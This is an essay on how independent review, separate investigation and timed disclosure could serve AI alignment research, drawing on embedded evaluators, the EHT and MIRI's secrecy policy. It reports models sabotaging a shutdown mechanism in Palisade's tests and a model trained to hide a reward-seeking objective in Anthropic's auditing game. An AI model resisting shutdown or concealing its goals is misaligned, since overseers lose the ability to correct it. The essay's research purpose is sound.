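In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this with 22 people who disagreed about the risk from AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent. The skeptics, mostly forecasters with excellent records on other questions, put it at 0.12 percent.

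The two groups looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organization would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers estimated that learning the answer would narrow the twenty-point gap between the groups by about one percentage point. Neither group moved much toward the other during the study.

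This counts against the worry that long contact with critics makes people conform, although the organizers had chosen people who disagreed strongly to begin with. It is less encouraging for anyone who hopes review will settle disputes. Much of the disagreement was about the longer term. For a wider set of severe harms from AI over the next thousand years, the skeptics gave a median forecast of 30 percent and the concerned group gave 40 percent. Supporters of two alignment agendas could similarly agree about every experiment possible before 2030 and still disagree about which agenda to fund.

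### Apes and scheming

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) criticized the field of research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers don't want. They compared this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. Herbert Terrace had hoped to show that a chimpanzee named Nim could form sentences. When his team studied video recordings, they found that Nim was largely copying signs his teachers had just made.

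Summerfield and colleagues argue that ape researchers relied too much on anecdotes, attributed human traits too readily and lacked a clear theory of what they were testing. Summerfield and colleagues saw similar faults in research on scheming and recommended better control conditions, among other things. If a model deceives someone in a test, researchers should run versions in which it has no reason to deceive, or has clearer instructions, to see whether the behavior changes.

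A dispute that year over shutdown tests shows how such criticism can expose a real weakness in an experiment and lead to a better one. Palisade Research had reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism so that they could finish a task. Rajamanoharan and Nanda, both at Google DeepMind, tried the test with instructions that made allowing shutdown the priority, and the resistance disappeared. Palisade then tested more models with clearer instructions. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that several still interfered with the mechanism, in some cases up to 97 percent of the time, and that small changes in wording had large effects.

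Neither exchange was a structured review, since nobody appointed the critics or required an answer. The critics weren't outsiders either, as Summerfield and colleagues wrote from UK AISI and Nanda works on alignment himself. They knew enough to find particular flaws that an outsider might have missed, though an outsider might have been more willing to ask whether the line of research was worth pursuing at all.

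### Teams that investigate separately

A group of critics can study the work closely without having any contact with one another. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, set up an experiment of this kind at Anthropic. They trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that rate a model's answers during training. They taught it about supposed errors in those programs, such as scoring recipes higher for including chocolate, and trained it not to admit its goal. Four teams who didn't know how it had been trained then had up to three days to work out what was wrong with it.

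Three teams found the hidden objective. They had access to the model's internal workings and its training data, and they used several methods, including interpretability tools, conversations with the model and searches of the data. The fourth team could only ask the model questions, and it failed. Since only one team had such limited access, the failure could partly reflect that team's skill, but it suggests that independent critics are of little use without enough access.

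Agreement between the teams is stronger evidence when they work separately. Suppose that each of two teams finds the true objective with probability 0.6 and otherwise settles on one of twenty equally likely wrong answers. If they work separately and agree, they are right about 98 percent of the time, because two mistaken teams would rarely choose the same wrong answer. If the second team instead copies the first team's answer half the time, they are right only about 70 percent of the time when they agree.

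A funder could review an agenda the same way, by asking three panels to write separate reports and compare them afterward. The benefit would be smaller if all the panelists had trained in the same field and shared its blind spots. The auditing game's organizers also knew the answer, so they could tell which teams had succeeded, whereas reviewers of an alignment agenda may wait years to find out whether they were right.

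### Outside reviewers at Anthropic and OpenAI

In 2026 two AI companies began letting outside reviewers work in their offices. The reviewers assess AI systems and the companies' claims about risk, not research agendas, but their agreements show in detail what independence can involve.

Six METR employees now have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants outsiders to examine the evidence and report their conclusions. A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms for Transluce are in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*,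 and those for Apollo are in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and in statements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks from Anthropic's models | OpenAI's internal tests of alignment | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control |
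| Publication | METR may publish, and Anthropic has no veto | Transluce controls its report but can't publish results on internal-only models | Apollo will publish two reports |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it within set categories, and decides what falls in them | OpenAI can request it for intellectual property and other non-public information | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |

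*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Apollo can also publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Transluce will give its full, unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so a body with some authority over the company will see material that the public can't.

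Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, soon complained that OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterization, Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September, but researchers interviewed for NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) thought the program fell far short of that.

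### What makes a reviewer independent

A reviewer's freedom to choose what to examine may matter as much as her freedom to report what she finds. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance of a fault in a model's training, and it is equally likely to be in any of ten parts. A reviewer who examines one part perfectly and finds nothing lowers the chance of a fault only to 47 percent. If the company knows where any fault is and steers her away from it, her report should not lower the chance at all. METR has some choice under its agreement with OpenAI, which selected one large training run but lets METR set its own priorities within it. Transluce can ask OpenAI for more access and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

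Financial independence is harder to judge. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. Donations fund METR, but several AI companies give it model access and computing credits. Anthropic thinks evaluators should own no equity in a company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially. But an evaluator that takes no money still needs the company to invite it back. METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that its need for good relations with companies shaped the process and led it to leave out some unflattering claims.

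Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges adds that METR is too small and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. This is a strong argument against treating METR as a regulator, but a weaker argument that its reports contain no information, since a reviewer with friends at a company can still publish damaging evidence. METR also works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a flaw in its methods could affect what the public believes about both companies.

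The right to publish matters most when readers would not otherwise know that a review had taken place. Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and a review finds a problem in 60 percent of unsafe models and, by mistake, in 10 percent of safe ones. After one clean report, the chance that the model is unsafe falls to 31 percent. If three independent reviewers must all publish, and all three reports are clean, it falls to 8 percent. But if the company can publish one clean report and withhold the other two, a reader who sees that report should still put the chance at 44 percent. Such selection is much harder when a reviewer can at least announce that the company has withheld something.

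Redaction is harder to defend against, because readers may see a conclusion without the evidence for it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so auditors have no accepted standard to apply. Reviewers have to rely on judgment, and others can correct that judgment only if they can see the evidence. The same is true of a panel reviewing alignment agendas, though a panel that works from published papers has less to redact.

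Zollman's networks include no reviewers, and nobody pays his agents, limits what they may examine or edits their findings. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2020) comes closer by adding a propagandist to the bandit model. The propagandist runs many studies and shares only those that happen to favor the worse option, which represents the loss of the right to publish. Policymakers who updated rationally on everything they saw could still reach the wrong conclusion, even while scientists reached the right one.

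*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner 2017) models how a company can bias a scientific community without bribing anyone. The company funds scientists whose methods already tend to favor its product, and those scientists become more productive and influential until the whole community is biased. An AI company that chooses its own reviewers could have the same effect without asking any of them to change what they write. Anthropic plans to propose, by December 15, 2026, how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them. Public money would weaken this kind of selection only if the companies also stopped choosing who receives it.

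## Holding results back for a time

Research teams that work separately eventually have to compare results. In staggered disclosure, a form of delayed disclosure, groups work apart until a set date, or until each has recorded its answer, and then share everything. They agree on the schedule before anyone knows the results, so nobody can later decide to keep a disappointing result private. Secrecy for safety or profit, by contrast, usually has no planned end, and whoever keeps the secret decides what to release.

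### A second round apart

In the example of the three researchers, method B works 60 percent of the time, but the researchers got only 3, 5 and 4 successes in their first ten trials each. Suppose they had agreed to share nothing until the end of the second round. The first researcher gives up on B, while the other two run ten more trials each and see 6 and 7 successes. When all three compare records, they have 25 successes in 50 trials, which gives a multiplier of 1.5^(50 − 50), or 1. They return to their starting credences of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and all three test B in the next round. If they had pooled their results after the first round, all three would have dropped B and the last 20 trials would not have happened.

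Even with the delay, someone will keep testing B after the comparison only if those 20 trials include at least 12 successes, which happens about 60 percent of the time. If the group waits one more round, the chance rises to about 75 percent, after accounting for the risk that the second or third researcher gives up in the meantime.

The example leaves out the harm from delay, which could be large for researchers who expect to have little time. It also leaves out duplicated work. Three real teams might each spend two months building the same testing software, and a team that found errors in a shared data set could not warn the others. Teams could avoid much of this waste by sharing software and reporting known data errors at the start, and holding back only their results.

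Nor does the example show that delay is better than paying someone to keep testing B, which would leave everyone free to talk.

### Sharing at intervals

Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018) tested the timing of communication directly in *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*. They put people in groups of three and asked each player to find the shortest round trip through 25 cities on a map. Players had 17 tries at each map, of up to 50 seconds each. Players in some groups always saw the other two players' previous routes, some saw them only on tries 4, 7, 10, 13 and 16, and some never saw them.

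| | Constant sharing | Sharing at intervals | No sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that found the shortest route | 33.3% | 48.3% | 44.1% |
| Different routes tried per group | 21.4 | 27.5 | 30.5 |
| Groups that found the shortest route when players could reload their own best one | 39.1% | 39.3% | 38.1% |

Groups that shared at intervals found the shortest route significantly more often than groups that shared constantly, once the researchers had adjusted for differences between maps and players. They found it only slightly more often than groups that never shared, a difference that could be due to chance, but their average route was clearly shorter. The breaks didn't add the extra time that Smaldino and colleagues would expect, because every group had the same 17 tries.

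The breaks seem to have helped because players came back with different routes to learn from. Even players who already had the best route in their group improved most when they saw the others' routes after a period apart. Players who shared constantly were more often close to the answer, with 22 or 23 of the 25 legs right. But they improved on those routes only 2.9 percent of the time, compared with 8.9 percent in groups with breaks.

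When players could reload their own best route with one click (last row of the table), they tried 20 to 29 percent fewer routes, and breaks no longer helped them find the shortest one. Research teams keep their code, notes and trained models, so they may be more like these players than the ones who had to redraw each route. A break is less useful if each team spends it refining the method it already has.

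Bernstein and colleagues tested only one interval between sharing rounds. They also didn't test groups that started from different assigned routes and shared constantly, so the experiment supports breaks over constant sharing but doesn't show whether assigning routes would have worked as well. They expect breaks to be useless on easy problems, and on problems so irregular that part of one good solution doesn't help in building another.

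In *Publish Late, Publish Rarely!*, Angere and Olsson (2017) used a simulated scientific community to study the dangers of unrestricted communication. They also looked at constraints on the quality of what scientists pass on. Staggered disclosure is compatible with publishing late but not with publishing rarely, because the groups are supposed to share everything in the end.

A quality bar can also bias the results that other people see. Suppose each of the three researchers publishes only when her credence that B is better reaches 0.9 or falls to 0.1. Nobody publishes after the first round. After the second, the third researcher has 11 successes in 20 trials and a credence of 0.9, so she publishes. The first researcher stopped testing B at 0.23, so her 3 successes in 10 trials go unpublished. People tend to give up on a method well before they are certain that it is bad, so the bar hides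 mostly unfavorable results. Sharing all results on a fixed date avoids this problem.

### Four teams and one black hole

Astronomers used staggered disclosure to make the first image of a black hole. The Event Horizon Telescope (EHT), a worldwide network of radio observatories, observed the center of the galaxy M87 in April 2017. So few sites took part that many images could fit the measurements, and the astronomers had to make a long series of choices to produce one. Astronomers who expected a ring might have made choices that produced one. According to *Robustness and the Event Horizon Telescope* (2024), trained astronomers could see signs of a ring in the measurements before anybody had made an image.

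*First M87 Event Horizon Telescope Results. IV* (2019) describes how the collaboration divided the imaging work among four teams and forbade them to discuss their images, or even which stations had produced poor data. Each team could process the data however it liked. After seven weeks the teams submitted their images to a website built to compare them, and only then looked at one another's work.

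All four images showed a ring about 40 microarcseconds across that was brighter in the south. The rings differed in thickness and in how their brightness varied. One team's image contained more than twice the total radio emission of any other, partly because the teams had made different assumptions about it. These differences showed which features depended on a team's choices.

The collaboration then ended the separate teams and worked openly. Its members wrote scripts for three imaging programs and chose the settings by testing them on artificial data made from known shapes. The shapes included a disk and a pair of blobs, so a setting that turned everything into a ring would have failed. They averaged the three resulting images to make the final one, as *Coloring Black Holes* (2026) explains.

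The four teams judged independently, but they all worked from the same day's observations. If a fault in the telescopes had put a false ring into the data, all four would probably have found that ring. They made no new observations during the seven weeks, so the bandit model does little to explain why separation helped them. The cascade model fits better, because each team recorded an answer before it could hear any other team's.

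The collaboration used the method again for the black hole at the center of the Milky Way, this time with five teams, but separated them less strictly. *First Sagittarius A\* Event Horizon Telescope Results. III* (2023) reports that the participants already knew from earlier work about problems in the data. Near the deadline, the organizers learned that the teams were uncomfortable submitting a single image, so they asked each team for three. A team that submits three images has more chances to match the others, which makes agreement between teams weaker evidence.

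No alignment project appears to have used sealed predictions or a timed release to keep its researchers independent. The auditing game at Anthropic came close, since its teams worked separately, but its purpose was to test whether audits can find a hidden objective. The EHT's procedure would suit disputes about how to interpret an experiment. Four teams could receive the same transcripts from a model suspected of scheming, and each could submit its probability that the model was scheming, with reasons, before seeing the others' answers.

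### Secrecy with no agreed date

Existing nondisclosure policies resemble this practice but can have a different purpose. In MIRI's *2018 Update*, executive director Nate Soares announced that MIRI would keep most results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit. It mainly feared that insights about alignment could also help people build more powerful AI.

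Some of Soares's other reasons concerned independence. MIRI's researchers reported that they thought more freely on closed retreats, where everyone knew the ideas would stay private. Soares also observed that early scientific work often came from solitary or isolated people, perhaps because they didn't have to keep translating their ideas into the language others were using. He expected holding results back to have substantial drawbacks, including less feedback from outsiders and more difficulty recruiting and raising money. He also accepted that the longer MIRI held back a result, the more likely someone else was to waste time finding it again.

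Two years later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that the private project Soares had been most excited about had "largely failed". He didn't know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Ambitious research often fails, so this is poor evidence that secrecy was the cause. But outsiders who had never seen the work could not help him find the cause, and might repeat the same mistake. OpenAI's policy director Jack Clark had welcomed MIRI's policy in Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), partly because it would generate data about the consequences, but a single organization with nothing to compare it to has generated little.

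Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) was also meant to stop the spread of ideas that speed up AI development. It classed projects as secret, private or public. A private project could become public only if everyone working on it and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agreed. The policy set no dates for release. Conjecture wanted even its employees to know as little as possible about secret projects they weren't working on, though it listed avoiding duplicate projects among the reasons to share information.

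Commercial secrecy sometimes has an end date. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a *Financial Times* report that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. The embargo is one-sided, because DeepMind's researchers can still read everyone else's papers. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, the company also bars some papers altogether, including comparisons that make its Gemini models look bad.

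Publication review can affect what people study. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewed papers there, mostly for how they would look, and that researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to get cleared. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* describes a WIRED report that the company had become more guarded about publishing negative findings on AI's economic effects, and that at least two employees had quit over it. A company that decides whether to publish after seeing the results can hold back the ones it dislikes. If these accounts are right, such review makes a field's work less varied and does nothing to keep its researchers' judgments independent.

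### Who could enforce a delay

The EHT's organizers could impose seven weeks of silence because the teams belonged to one collaboration and worked on data it controlled. Nobody has that kind of control over alignment research as a whole. A company can bind its own staff, and Conjecture planned to use nondisclosure agreements and to fire anyone who leaked on purpose. A funder could require a delay as a condition of its grants and withhold the last payment until each team had deposited its results. But neither could stop researchers it doesn't employ or fund from publishing first.

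Teams also have a reason to break the agreement, since whoever publishes a discovery first usually gets the credit. A promise to publish all the reports together, with equal credit, would weaken that temptation, and so would a short delay. Conjecture observed that people keep a secret more easily for a month than for ten years, and in small groups than in large ones. It calculated that if each of 30 people has a 95 percent chance of keeping a secret, the chance that all of them do is 21 percent. For two teams of three people, the same calculation gives 74 percent. A leak also does less harm here than under Conjecture's policy, because it reduces the teams' independence somewhat but doesn't spread dangerous information.

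The teams also need a rule for teams that finish late. If each of four teams has a 90 percent chance of finishing on time, all four will do so only 66 percent of the time. If no team can share until every team has finished, the slowest one holds up the rest. It works better to set a fixed date on which each team submits whatever it has.

Sealed answers need less policing. Each team writes its conclusion in a file and publishes a cryptographic hash of it, a short code that anyone can compute from the file but that cannot practically be turned back into it. A one-word answer would be easy to guess, so the team should add some random text to the file before hashing it. When the team later reveals the file, others can check that it matches the hash. A match proves that the answer existed before the other teams revealed theirs. It doesn't prove that the teams never talked, and a dishonest team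 could publish hashes of several answers and reveal only the best. A public register with one entry per team would prevent teams from choosing among several answers in this way.

A delay is easiest to enforce on AI agents, because whoever runs the team controls what each agent can read. Chen's and Gao's groups could repeat their comparisons with a forum that opens only after every tenth experiment, to test whether Bernstein's result holds for research tasks, where agents keep their best code.

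### Results about systems in use

Waiting seven weeks to share results about a black hole was harmless, but the same wait could do harm if the results concerned an AI system that people were using. Suppose a system carries out a million tasks a day, and a flaw in its monitor lets through one harmful action in every ten million tasks. That is one harmful action every ten days, so a team that found the flaw and kept quiet for seven weeks would allow about five.

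Governments and the public already object to shorter delays. In 2025, Google released a six-page safety document for Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks after making the model publicly available. British lawmakers accused the company of "a troubling breach of trust", according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). Google DeepMind defended its conduct. Exempting released models from the delay would not be enough, either. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) warns that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release.

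A team in this position could tell the system's operator at once and still keep the finding from the other teams. The operator might then change the monitor, so the other teams would need a saved copy of the old version to finish their tests. If they found the same flaw without a hint, the operator would have good reason to believe it was real. If they didn't, the first team might have raised a false alarm.

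Similarly, security researchers who find a flaw in software commonly tell the maker first and publish after a fixed period, often 90 days, whether or not the maker has fixed it. The new agreements between AI companies and outside assessors let the company see a report early but don't always guarantee that the public will see the findings later. Transluce, for example, has announced no date after which it may publish its results on OpenAI's internal-only models.
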